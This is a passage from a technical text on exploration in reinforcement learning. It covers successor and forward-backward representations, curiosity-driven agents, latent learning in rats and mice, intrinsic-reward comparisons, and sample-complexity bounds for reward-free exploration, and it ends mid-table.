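An intrinsic reward influences where an agent goes. How quickly the agent can use that experience when food appears depends on what it has stored. An agent with a one-step world model still has to work out a route. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores part of that work in advance. For each starting point s and each state x, it holds the expected number of future arrivals at x, with later arrivals discounted:

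M(s, x) = E[1(s₁ = x) + γ 1(s₂ = x) + γ² 1(s₃ = x) + …]

The term 1(s₁ = x) is 1 if the first state the agent reaches is x and 0 otherwise. In the junction maze, with a discount of 0.9 and a random choice at J, the entries are:

| From | Arrivals at J | Arrivals at L | Arrivals at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| J, turning left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| J, turning right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent always reaches J on its first step. It reaches each room one step later with probability 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

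To get a value, the agent multiplies each entry by the reward at that state and adds the results. With food in L, the left turn is worth 1 and the right turn 0. If the designer moves the food to R and the agent's record of rewards changes to match, the two values swap without any new runs. The reward-driven agent in the same position needed ten runs on average just to find the food. The value of leaving S is 0.45 before and after the move, because an agent that turns at random finds the food half the time, whether it is in L or R.

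The agent can learn these entries with the temporal-difference rule, using an arrival at x in place of the reward:

δ = 1(s′ = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)

It does this for every x, so an unrewarded run into R still improves its knowledge of how to reach R.

Each entry combines many steps into one number, so the entries adapt slowly to changes in the maze itself. If someone locks the door to R, the entry for arrivals at R from S stays at 0.45 until further runs reduce it. An agent with a one-step world model needs to correct only the result of the right turn before it recalculates.

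The stored numbers also depend on the policy the agent followed while exploring. An agent that had always turned left would have stored 0.9 arrivals at L from S and none at R, so if the food moved to R, it would compute a value of 0 for leaving S. Random exploration can mislead an agent too. Suppose S has a second exit that leads, in two steps, to a room C with a smaller meal worth 0.6, while the full meal is in R. The agent computes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the exit towards C and 0.45 for the exit towards J, so it goes to C. It could have had 0.9 by going to J and deliberately turning right. The 2026 paper on the five groups of rats uses this dependence on past behaviour to explain why different kinds of unrewarded exposure have different effects.

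### Forward-backward representations

The agent chose C because its numbers described a random walker, and it was about to stop being one. Each possible reward has its own best policy, and each policy has its own expected arrivals. In 2021 Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier published a way to learn all of these together. They give every policy in a large family a label z, which is a list of numbers, and approximate the arrivals under that policy by a product of two learned representations:

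M_z(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x)

The forward representation F summarises where the agent goes if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. The backward representation B describes state x as a destination. F and B are both lists of numbers, and their dot product multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

When a reward arrives, the agent computes a label from it, z = Σ r(x)B(x), and takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z. This product is the value of the action, because summing arrivals times rewards over all states gives exactly F · z. (In large environments, the sum over states becomes an average over stored experience.)

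Vectors of three numbers are enough for the maze with the extra room C, provided that food appears only in the rooms. Let B be (1, 0, 0) for L, (0, 1, 0) for R and (0, 0, 1) for C. With the full meal in R and the smaller one in C, the label is (0, 1, 0.6). The policy with this label turns right at J, so F for the exit towards J is (0, 0.9, 0), and its product with the label is 0.9. For the exit towards C, F is (0, 0, 0.9) and the product is 0.54. The agent now goes to J because that exit has the larger product, and it needed no practice with this arrangement of food.

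Training uses no task reward. The agent draws many labels at random and, for each one, corrects its predicted arrivals on stored transitions. According to Mohamed and colleagues, such representations have shown zero-shot generalisation, meaning good performance on a new task before any practice on it. The method still has to compress, so if food could appear in a thousand places and the lists had only fifty entries, the agent would have to treat some of those places as partly the same. The agent also has no reliable B for a room it never reached while exploring.

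### The first large study of curiosity alone

Before 2018, researchers had mostly used curiosity to supplement a task score. Burda and colleagues rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, including 48 Atari video games. The agents saw neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended, which can leak information about the task. The researchers used the score only afterwards, to measure what the agents had learned.

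The curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used inverse-dynamics features, and in 70% when they used features from a fixed random network. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict the longer a game lasts, and losing brings back the familiar full wall. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore learns to keep the ball in play and scores points as a by-product. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

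In some games, including Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play, and even beating random play is weak evidence of skill. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity tends to align with the game score because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the results depend as much on the games' design as on curiosity, and a warehouse or a hospital ward may offer no similar progression.

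In a small test of transfer in the same study, agents that had explored the first Mario level learned to explore the second faster than new agents did. The advantage was weaker on the third level, whose colours change from day to night, and appeared there only with inverse-dynamics features. Random features had been good enough for exploring a single level, but they did not carry over when the level's appearance changed.

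### Seeking states with unpredictable futures

Later work has moved from predicting the next observation to predicting where the agent will be after many steps. Mohamed and colleagues train two networks. One, φ, represents a state together with the action taken there. The other, ψ, represents a later state from the same run, picked at a random delay, with longer delays less likely. Training makes the two representations similar when the later state really did follow and dissimilar when it comes from elsewhere in the data. The intrinsic reward is the remaining distance:

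r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_later)‖

For a perfectly trained model, the expected reward would be

E[r] = H(S_later given s, a) + E[log p(s_later)]

The first term rewards actions that can lead to many different futures. The second is lower when those futures are states the agent has rarely visited. The agent therefore looks for places that could lead to many states it already knows, without being able to tell which it will reach. It reaches some new states along the way, these become known, and the process repeats. In the junction maze, the step from S is rewarded more than either turn because it can still lead to both rooms. The representations are closely related to the successor representation, which also records where the agent tends to go from each state and action.

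Mohamed and colleagues tested this reward on simulated robots without any task score and counted the distinct positions each one reached. A four-legged robot and a humanoid navigated mazes, and a robot arm could move a cube between two bins. In all three settings, the new reward led to wider coverage than random network distillation, prediction error with inverse-dynamics features, active pre-training or random actions. The humanoid learned to leave its U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which no agent trained with an older reward discovered.

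The result was less clear against a recent rival that rewards an agent for getting far, measured in travel time, from the states it remembers from the current run. The two methods were about equal with the four-legged robot. The new one did better with the humanoid, though less consistently, and worse with the arm. It was clearly ahead in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because their agent values a state for what it may lead to, while the rival's agent values it for its distance from remembered states.

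More experience kept helping, but with diminishing returns. The four-legged robot had reached about 1,120 positions after 30 million steps and 2,500 after 500 million, so nearly 17 times as much experience slightly more than doubled its coverage.

Coverage measures where a robot went but gives little evidence of what it could do next. The agents' results in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the same kind of survival game, come closer to measuring useful knowledge. They track how often an agent completes items on the designers' list, such as making a tool, and the new reward again outperformed the older ones. Mohamed and colleagues leave combining their reward with task rewards to future work, so these experiments do not show how much exploration would help the agents once they had a task.

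### Planning after a random walk

Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, directly tested whether agents could later use what they had learned without even an intrinsic reward. The agents learned from long random walks through two simulated mazes, Large and Giant, and received goals only afterwards. Because the walks were random, the choice of experience could not have favoured those goals.

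The method learns two things from the walk. A local model predicts the result of a single action. A temporal model estimates how much more likely the walker is to be at y exactly τ steps after x than to be at y in general:

G(x, y, τ) = log [p(y given x, τ) / p(y)]

The researchers train the network to distinguish pairs of observations τ steps apart from random pairs. It treats delays separately, from 1 step up to 8,192, whereas the successor representation adds all delays together into one number.

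Short and long delays contain different information. Kong and colleagues prove, for an idealised random walk, that very short delays reveal the length of the shortest open path between two points, so a spot just behind a wall counts as far away. Long delays reveal which regions connect. If a narrow doorway joins two rooms, a walker's position soon stops indicating which corner it started in, but it indicates the starting room for much longer. At extremely long delays, it no longer indicates the room either.

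To reach a goal, the agent predicts the result of each possible action and estimates how much that result would raise the probability of arriving at the goal after each possible delay. It takes the action with the largest increase at any delay, observes its actual position, and repeats. The model does not change while the agent travels, so a success is zero-shot. The agents reached the goal in 97% of attempts in Large and 85% in Giant when traveling between randomly chosen, distant points. With overhead images instead of coordinates, the figures were 95% and 78%.

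On a standard set of five start and goal pairs per maze, Kong and colleagues also varied the walk:

| Random walk | Success in Large | Success in Giant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million steps | 45% | 1% |
| 1 million steps | 91% | 49% |
| 4 million steps | 92% | 76% |
| 4 million steps in half of the maze | 24% | 3% |

Even the shortest walk visited every open square, on average 136 times in Large and 73 times in Giant. The agents that learned from it therefore failed because they had too little repeated evidence about how places connect. The last row shows the effect of missing places, which more walking elsewhere did not make up for.

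Most of the other methods rarely or never reached the goals on the standard set after learning from random data, but the comparison is uneven. The other methods had 1 million transitions from random low-level actions, while the new method's temporal model had 4 million moves on a regular grid. The amount of data cannot explain the whole gap, since the new method reached 91% in Large after 1 million steps, compared with 49% for the best alternative, but the type of movement may explain some of it.

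The results do not extend far beyond navigation within a familiar maze. Each model works only in the environment where the random walk took place. In a test with a robot arm and a cube, the researchers replaced the random walk with recordings of an expert, some with added noise. The agents show latent learning, with the reservation that they received the goal as an observation to match, whereas Tolman and Honzik's rats had to discover that there was food.

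Trappe (2026), in *Phasor Agents*, reports the same pattern in a very different learner, a small network of coupled oscillators that replays its experience offline. The network was competent as soon as reward appeared. Trappe describes the experiments as small-scale, so they add only modest support.

### Adding an intrinsic bonus to an external reward

A designer who adds an intrinsic reward to the task reward usually gives it a weight:

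r = r_extrinsic + β r_intrinsic

The weight β sets how much novelty counts relative to the task. Amin and colleagues classify an agent that uses both as a reward-based explorer, because the task score influences which actions it tries.

The bonus helps most when the task reward is rare. Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms with a single reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. An agent with only that reward never found it in any trial, so it had nothing to learn from. With a curiosity bonus, agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers also tested five Atari games with rare rewards, giving the score a weight of 1 and curiosity a weight of 0.01 without tuning either. The bonus improved the result in four of them.

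The agent's values now predict the sum of food and novelty. If the novelty fades, the distortion is temporary. Suppose L contains food worth 1 and is well known to the agent, while the n-th visit to R brings a novelty bonus of 1/√n with a weight of 2. The first visit to R is worth 2, and the fourth is worth 1, the same as the food. From the fifth visit on, L is the better choice, and the agent settles on it, as the designer wanted.

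A bonus that does not fade changes which policy is best. If R always brought a weighted bonus of 1.5, the agent would maximize its total reward by ignoring the food forever. In long tasks, even a tiny bonus can have this effect. With a discount of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 on every step adds up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2. If eating food worth 1 ends the run, the agent does better by never eating it, and more training would make it better at avoiding the food.

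Several intrinsic rewards persist as the agent learns. Distinguishable skills continue to earn reward after the agent has mastered them, and a place with many options remains empowering. Mohamed and colleagues see it as an advantage that their reward does not fall to zero, as they say random network distillation and prediction error eventually do. A lasting reward is useful if the agent should keep exploring, but when combined with a task reward, it moves the optimum away from the task. Even when prediction error shrinks, the reward based on it may not, because designers often rescale it. Burda and colleagues divided their curiosity reward by a running estimate of its variability to make learning more stable, which can keep the bonus large while the error falls.

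The designer can lower β during training, but exploration may then end before the agent has found the food. Alternatively, the agent can keep two sets of values. It chooses actions using values that include the bonus, while Q-learning uses the same transitions to estimate values for the food alone. After training, the agent acts on the food values, and the bonus has affected only the experience from which it learned them.

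## What happens when the same learner gathers its experience differently

An agent that keeps separate values for food and novelty already separates what it learns from how it gathers experience. Researchers can study this separation by giving several agents the same network, loss and number of steps, and changing only the rule each agent uses to choose actions. Any consistent difference in what the networks learn must then come from their experience, not from reward's effect on the learning updates.

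Suppose two agents train identical world models in the junction maze. One turns left and right equally often, while the other turns left on 99 runs in 100. Let I be the amount of information that an agent's turns at J carry about the room that follows. It is calculated from the same difference of entropies as empowerment, but uses the turns the agent actually makes rather than the best possible mixture. I is 0.69 for the agent that turns both ways equally and 0.06 for the one that mostly turns left. On the second agent's data, a model that ignores the turn and always predicts L is right 99% of the time, so learning what a right turn does would barely improve its accuracy.

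In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that knowing the action cannot improve a network's predictions on a set of situations and actions by more than this quantity, I, however large the network is. They also describe the failure in simulated robots, where a video model trained on successful demonstrations tends to ignore the robot's commands and generate a future in which the task goes well. They then collected extra data with an intrinsic reward for actions that can be identified from their outcomes and for states missing from the existing data. A model trained on 3,000 demonstrations and 500 of these extra episodes followed commands to the robot's hand as faithfully as one trained on 300,000 demonstrations. In the tests with images, none of the other exploration methods consistently improved this ability, so leaving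 out the task reward does not by itself produce useful data.

### A tree maze with one adjustable probability

Demonstrations and exploration are two extremes, and Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) varied the mixture of the two step by step in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*. Their simulated maze is a tree with 127 nodes, of which 63 are junctions and 64 are dead ends. The agent starts each run at the entrance and can go left, right or back at a junction. A water port, always in the same dead end, gives a reward of 1.

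Every agent trains the same predictive network. Before a move, the network combines its memory of earlier moves, the current node and the intended action into 16 numbers that describe the coming transition. After the move, it forms a second description using the node the agent reached. Training reduces the gap between the two descriptions and the errors the network makes when predicting the next node and whether there is water.

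When exploring, the agent favours actions with a high expected information gain, meaning that the next node should greatly reduce its uncertainty about the transition. When seeking reward, it builds a map of values by averaging the water it has predicted at each node over the last 50 runs and spreading these values along the connections it has observed. It then always moves to the neighbouring node with the highest value.

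A single probability, p, controls how the agent mixes exploration with seeking reward. At each exploratory step, the agent switches to seeking reward with probability p. It continues until it reaches the water and must then explore for seven steps. With p = 0 it only explores, and with p = 0.05 it switches about once in 20 exploratory steps. Because a search for water can take many moves, p is not the share of time the agent spends seeking reward.

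Shilova and colleagues trained 30 agents at each setting. The more readily an agent switched to seeking reward, the more slowly it learned the maze's transitions and the worse its final predictions were. However, agents reached the water fastest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05. Like the unfed rats, purely exploratory agents had learned more than their behaviour showed. They had learned where the water was, since every network predicts water, but they had no rule for going back to it.

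Many strongly reward-driven agents had not learned where the water was and predicted little reward at the port. They had built their value maps from a few branches, and following those maps kept them in the same branches, so they seldom gathered the evidence that would have corrected the maps. The switching rule probably made this worse, because an agent with a wrong map could not return to exploring until it had found the water. The best value of p might have been higher if each search had had a time limit.

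The researchers also looked at how the network arranges its 16-number descriptions. If one treats each description as a point in space, a walk through the maze becomes a path between points. They measured three properties of these paths:

- **Alignment with depth.** As the agent walks from the entrance to a dead end, do the points move steadily in one direction? The measure is the rank correlation between depth in the maze and position along the main direction of the path. A value of 1 means that the order is perfect.
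- **Grouping by direction.** Of the points closest to a given one, what share belongs to moves in the same direction, into the maze or out of it?
- **Tortuosity.** How much longer is the path than the straight line between its ends? Three steps of length 1 between points 1.5 apart give a tortuosity of 2.

Exploratory agents did better on all three. The loss doesn't directly reward this arrangement, so it must have developed from the mixture of transitions the network saw. An orderly arrangement might help an agent to generalise, but the experiment doesn't test that, because the water never moved and no agent had to use its map for a new goal.

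### The same network trained on the paths of mice

The tree has the same layout as a real labyrinth built for mice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each of 20 mice free access to the labyrinth for seven hours. Ten were thirsty and could get water at one dead end. All ten found the water within 2,000 seconds, and their rate of wrong turns fell by almost two thirds over about ten rewards.

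The thirsty mice still spent 84% of their time in the labyrinth exploring, rather than heading directly to the water or the exit. The mice with water at home spent 95% of theirs exploring. Both groups found new dead ends equally efficiently, and most thirsty mice kept exploring after a drink.

Shilova and colleagues trained a separate copy of their network on each thirsty mouse's sequence of nodes. They measured how widely each mouse roamed by the entropy of its node visits, divided by the maximum possible entropy for 127 nodes. Networks trained on the sequences of mice that roamed more widely had more orderly arrangements on all three measures.

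This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with agents, because nobody assigned the mice to explore more or less. The mice also covered a narrow range, with visits about as evenly spread as those of agents with p between 0 and 0.025, so even the least exploratory mice resembled only mildly reward-driven agents. The orderly maps are in networks trained on the mice's paths, and the study includes no recordings from the mice's brains.

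Modelling by Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, also suggests that mice do much of their learning about the layout of a three-dimensional labyrinth before their first reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could still learn the routes, but they learned later than normal mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently. Although this comparison involves different learners, much of the mutants' disadvantage seems to have come from the experience they gathered.

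### Twenty-four intrinsic rewards, one framework

Shilova and colleagues used only one kind of exploration. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards: nine for curiosity, four for entropy and eleven for competence. All the agents use DreamerV3, in which an agent repeatedly collects experience, trains a world model on it, and then trains its policy on short sequences that the world model generates ("training in imagination").

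In the main comparison, neither the intrinsic reward nor the task reward sends gradients into the world model during exploration, so the intrinsic reward can affect the model only by changing which experience the agent collects. The researchers repeated the comparison with three kinds of world model. One reconstructs each observation, another predicts a compressed version of the next observation, and the third matches its internal state to a compressed version of the current observation.

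To test an agent on a task, Keller and colleagues train a reward predictor on the stored experience, train a task policy in imagination, and measure the policy's zero-shot score in the real environment. This test is easier than the one Tolman and Honzik gave their rats, because the stored experience includes the task's rewards.

The first tests covered 25 tasks in which simulated bodies have to balance, reach or run. The agents sensed their own bodies directly, for example through joint positions, and explored for a million steps. Many of the intrinsic rewards led to scores that matched those of an agent trained on the task. However, these scores are averages over only the middle half of the tasks, so they leave out those where exploration worked worst.

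Craftax-Classic, the survival game, was much harder. After 5 million steps of exploration from images, the best zero-shot policy reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Rewarding plain prediction error worked very well, while many of the entropy and competence rewards were no better than random exploration. Exploration still worked well when a simulated walker had to use a camera, so images alone can't explain the difficulty. A Craftax player has to combine steps in the right order, such as finding wood and stone before making a pickaxe. An agent may therefore have to discover a chain of actions before its world model can predict the later ones.

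### From standing to walking and running

Keller and colleagues also used the two-legged walker to test transfer. They trained one agent for a million steps on a reward for standing, and others for the same number of steps in the same environment on intrinsic rewards. They then used each agent's world model to train new policies for standing, walking and running, without further practice. An agent that has become good at standing mostly collects data about standing, so one would expect its model to have little information about running.

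Keller and colleagues measured transfer to walking and running as the difference between each agent's score and the Stand-trained agent's, expressed as a percentage of the score from task-specific training. Curiosity transferred best. With images, entropy rewards also did well, but competence rewards did much worse. They say exploration can produce a model as useful, or nearly as useful, as a task-supervised agent's.

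The comparison with the Stand-trained agent doesn't isolate the effect of experience, because that agent differs from the exploring agents in its learning updates as well as its data. When an agent trains on a task reward, gradients from the reward and value predictions flow into its world model, but the exploring agents' world models receive no such gradients. The comparison among the 24 intrinsic rewards doesn't have this problem.

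Keller and colleagues and Shilova and colleagues also train a world model in every condition. Their experiments therefore isolate the effect of experience on a learner that is already being trained to predict its surroundings. They cannot show how reward gradients alone shape a representation, as they did in the blind navigation agents, which had no prediction loss. Both studies use simulations, and in the tree maze the network receives each node's number instead of an image to interpret.

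Even in simulation, exploration does not teach agents every skill. In a virtual kitchen where a robot arm had to handle six objects, one curiosity-driven agent opened the microwave on every attempt, but none of the 24 intrinsic rewards led to success with a hinged cabinet.

### Adapting to a task after exploration

An agent may get more out of its exploration if it can practise the task a little. To test this, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but reset the reward predictor and the task policy. The new policy first trained for 5,000 updates in imagination, with the world model frozen. The agent then practised the real task, and its world model resumed learning, now with the task reward included.

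The best result in Craftax-Classic came from Never Give Up, an intrinsic reward for novelty. It multiplies how much a state differs from others in the same run by how much it differs from what the agent has seen over its whole training. After 500,000 steps of practice, the agent scored 15.8, while one that had started from scratch scored 5.9. A player gets 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in a game, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024, *Craftax*). The scores correspond to roughly 16 and 6 achievements.

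The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score, though this comparison doesn't count the explorer's 5 million exploration steps. Some of the explorer's advantage may also come from its stored experience, which it kept and continued to learn from.

The results for individual rewards do not divide neatly along the lines of the three families. The gains below show how far the adapted agent outscored one trained from scratch, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score. Each gain is an average over nine settings: the walker with body sensors, the walker with images and Craftax-Classic, each with the three kinds of world model.

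| Intrinsic reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL, which measures distance in features learned from stored experience | Entropy | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
| Prediction error in the world model's own features | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | Curiosity | 12.8% |
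| Unpredictable futures, after Mohamed and colleagues | Curiosity | 0.8% |
| A variant of active pre-training | Entropy | −1.7% |

Curiosity was the strongest family overall, but the highest and lowest averages in this table both came from entropy rewards, so a designer who chose a reward by family alone could get poor results.

The reward for unpredictable futures led to the widest coverage in several of Mohamed and colleagues' own tests, yet it brought almost no gain here. One possible reason is that wide coverage doesn't necessarily produce a useful world model. Another is that Keller and colleagues had to adapt the reward to their framework. The reward compares a state with one that comes about 100 steps later on average, if the run isn't cut short, but imagined sequences last only 15 steps. During policy training, the version in the table could therefore compare only states that were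 close together in time.

### Too much practice in a frozen model

Keller and colleagues trained a new policy in imagination for 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 updates, averaging the results over seven of the best intrinsic rewards. For the walker with images, more training improved both the zero-shot score and the later adaptation. In Craftax-Classic, zero-shot scores rose up to 50,000 updates and then stopped rising, while adaptation was worse at 50,000 than at 5,000 and much worse at 500,000.

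They suspect that the world model represents familiar situations well and the next steps of the game badly. A policy that trains longer inside the model learns to exploit what the model already contains and becomes less likely to try anything else. Suppose the model of the junction maze includes a small meal in L but is based on hardly any data from R, where the full meal is. After brief training in imagination the agent might turn left 70% of the time, and after long training 99.9%. When real practice starts, the briefly trained agent enters R on 30 runs in 100 and soon corrects the model. The agent with long training enters R once in a thousand runs, so although its world model can learn again, the policy collects almost no new data for it.

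The policies with 500,000 updates were trained alongside the model during exploration, whereas those with 5,000 and 50,000 updates were trained from scratch in a finished model. This difference complicates comparisons with the 500,000-update policies, but it does not affect the decline between 5,000 and 50,000 updates.

Other experiments support the idea that a fixed model becomes inadequate as the policy changes. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), agents trained in imagination to play two puzzle games kept improving as long as their world model was updated with new experience. With a frozen model, they did equally well early on but soon levelled off, because as their policy changed they reached situations increasingly unlike those in the model's training data.

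Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, examined the mechanism more closely by training DreamerV3 agents on another agent's data. For each of 31 tasks, an active agent learned by acting, and a tandem agent then trained on the same batches in the same order. The two differed only in their random starting weights, but the tandem agent usually did worse. In a simple maze, the active agent reached the goal through squares that typically appeared 650 times in the stored data. The tandem agent strayed onto squares that typically appeared 37 times, and it never solved the maze.

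Small errors in a world model can make a bad action look good. An active agent tries the action, sees what happens and corrects the model. A tandem agent can't try the action itself, so its policy can come to depend on the error. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step, its performance still declined, slightly in some tasks and considerably in others. A world model is accurate mainly in the states visited by the agent that collected its data, and another agent's policy may lead to different states.

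Broader data reduces the problem. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* that ordinary learning algorithms could match or beat methods designed for fixed datasets if the data came from unrewarded exploration. Chen and colleagues obtained a similar result with world models. Agents trained on stored data from exploration driven by ensemble disagreement generally did better than the agents that had collected it, and on some tasks they matched agents that learned from the task reward while acting in the environment. Data from late in task training, when the active agent was already skilled, covered fewer situations, and agents that learned from it alone did even worse than those given the full record of successes and failures.

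But exploration was a poor source of data for the hardest tasks. When a four-legged robot had to run using images, or an arm had to pick up an object and place it, agents trained on purely exploratory data scored far below those trained on task data. Much of the exploratory data was irrelevant to the task. For the running robot, an equal mixture of task reward and exploration bonus could work better than task reward alone, especially for agents that learned from stored data. As in the tree maze, some exploration improved performance but too much reduced it, and the best proportion varied from task to task.

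## How fast each regime learns

Sample efficiency is the amount of interaction an agent needs to reach a given performance. For an explorer, that must include the steps it takes before the task appears as well as those after. The best explorer that Keller and colleagues trained in Craftax-Classic needed far less practice than a new agent, but it had already spent 5 million steps exploring. A reward-driven agent takes steps only after the task appears, and how many it needs depends above all on how often it comes across a reward.

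### A lock with twenty turns

Suppose a maze has n junctions in a row. At each junction, one turn leads onward and the other leads to a dead end, where the run stops. The food behind the last junction is worth 1, and nothing else brings a reward. The maze is like a combination lock with n binary choices, because only one sequence of turns reaches the food.

An agent that turns at random at n two-way junctions gets every turn right with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its first success takes 2ⁿ attempts on average. That is 8 attempts for three junctions, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty.

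Learning from reward alone cannot shorten the wait for the first reward. All values start at 0 and no run brings a reward, so the temporal-difference error is 0 at every step. In REINFORCE, the reward and the expected reward are both 0, so the weights don't change. With either method, the agent still turns as randomly after a million failures as it did on its first run.

With one-step updates, the first success raises only the value of the last correct turn, as it would in the rats' fourteen-unit maze. To raise the value of the turn before that, the agent has to get through the first nineteen junctions by luck again, which takes another 524,288 attempts on average. Then it has to get through the first eighteen, and so on. In total, the agent needs about 2.1 million attempts before it has a value above 0 for the first turn. Updating each stored run backwards from the end would save about the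 last million of these attempts.

The same lock is easy for an agent with a world model. At each dead end, the agent learns which turn was wrong, so on the next run it can repeat the turns it knows and guess at the first one it doesn't. It makes at most one mistake per junction, so it needs at most 21 runs. On average, half of its guesses are right and it needs 11. It can learn the turns before there is any food in the maze.

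The explorer learns faster because it remembers dead ends and deliberately returns to the edge of what it has explored. Wandering at random without a reward would be as slow as guessing with one, because a random walker also gets through all twenty junctions only about once in a million runs. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) note more generally in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that a random walk can take exponential time to reach a distant corner with a high reward. A reward-driven agent with a world model and a novelty bonus could open the lock about as fast as an explorer.

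Learning speed also depends on whether the agent can recognize a wrong turn from the next state. Suppose wrong turns lead to further junctions, just as right ones do, so that the maze branches into 1,048,576 rooms with food in only one of them. Even an explorer that never enters the same room twice then has to search about 524,000 rooms on average before it finds the food.

### Information in one run

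The difference between the two learners can be put in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If a run succeeds with probability p, then finding out whether it succeeded is worth

p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits on average. This is never more than 1, and it is 1 only when p is one half. On the lock with twenty turns, a random attempt succeeds so rarely that its outcome is worth about 0.00002 bits. The right sequence is one of 2²⁰, so identifying it takes 20 bits. At 0.00002 bits per attempt that comes to just under a million attempts, in line with the direct calculation.

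A success-or-failure signal therefore carries the least information at the start of a hard task. It carries more as the agent improves, then less again as success becomes predictable. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits from each outcome on average.

Observed next states can contain much more information than a reward with two possible outcomes. If a step can lead to any of 100 equally likely states, observing the result provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a run of 20 such steps provides about 133. On the lock, each newly tried turn provides 1 bit, so the explorer collects its 20 bits in 11 runs. Rewards can also carry more than one bit if they have more than two possible values. A score with 1,024 possible levels can carry up to 10 bits. A small reward for each correct turn would give a reward-driven agent the same information as the dead ends, but the designer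 would have to know the correct turns already.

A signal can supply more bits without being more useful. The lamp at J, which is randomly blue or red, supplies 1 bit on every run but no information about the food. If the lamp were replaced with a screen of 10,000 dots, each randomly black or white, every look at the screen would supply 10,000 bits. Whether the food is in L or R is a single bit. An agent that tries to predict everything therefore has 10,000 times as much to learn from the screen as from the food, and what it learns about one random pattern doesn't help it predict the next.

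Random dots are an extreme case, since no task could depend on them. Most of what an exploring agent learns could matter for some task, though perhaps not for the one it is later given. A mathematical theory of exploration estimates how much this breadth slows learning.

### Exploring before the reward is known

Jin and colleagues divided the problem into two phases. In the first, the agent acts without any reward for a number of episodes and records its states and actions. In the second, it receives a reward function and has to compute a policy from those records alone. The same records have to work for every reward function, including one an opponent has chosen to make the task as hard as possible.

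Four quantities determine the cost:

- **S** is the number of states. (In the junction maze the letter stood for the starting point.)
- **A** is the number of actions available in each state.
- **H** is the number of steps in an episode, and no longer the entropy.
- **ε** is the permitted shortfall. Each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the policy's expected total over the episode may be at most ε below the best possible.

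Jin and colleagues proved that in the worst case, any method needs at least on the order of

S²AH²/ε²

episodes of exploration. "On the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. Halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the number of episodes by four, and doubling the number of states does the same. When the agent knows the reward from the start, the corresponding figure is SAH²/ε². Not knowing the reward costs a factor of S.

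The factor of S arises because the agent has to know more about each action when the reward could be anything. If it knows the reward, it needs only one number for each action, the average value of the places the action leads to. Otherwise it needs the probabilities of all S next states, accurately enough that their total error stays small. The proof uses a room in which every action leads to one of many other rooms with almost equal probability. A later reward may lie in the rooms that one action slightly favours, and the agent can exploit this only if it has learned which rooms they are. With about S such starting rooms, placed at the ends of a branching corridor, the agent needs on the order of S²A/ε² episodes. The rewards then continue for the rest of the episode, so a small mistake at the beginning loses H times as much reward. To make up for this, the agent must reduce its error by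 a factor of H, which takes H² times as many episodes.

The same paper gives a method that comes close to the limit. For each state, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for getting there and learns policies for reaching it with an ordinary reward-driven algorithm. It then follows randomly chosen policies from this collection, estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded data, and uses them to plan once the real reward is specified. The agent can ignore states that it could hardly ever reach. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes on average, even the maximum reward there adds at most H millionths to the expected return.

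*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) settled the remaining power of H for environments whose rules may change between steps of an episode. In the worst case, learning these environments takes at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, which matches the best known method apart from logarithmic factors. In the proof, the agent may wait at the start, and the reward, revealed later, determines when it should have left. The agent therefore has to learn the consequences of leaving at many different steps, which adds the third factor of H.

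The cost falls if the reward cannot depend on what the agent recorded. Suppose someone draws up a list of possible rewards independently of the exploration, and the list is no longer than some polynomial in S, A and H. For this case, Ridel and Cohen give a method with a cost on the order of

SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε

The first term dominates when ε is small enough. It is also the order required for a single known reward.

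An agent that has estimated 100 probabilities will have overestimated some and underestimated others. These errors largely cancel when the reward is fixed beforehand, but an opponent who chooses the reward afterwards can put it in the rooms whose probabilities the agent overestimated.

| What is known about the reward | Leading term |
|---|---|
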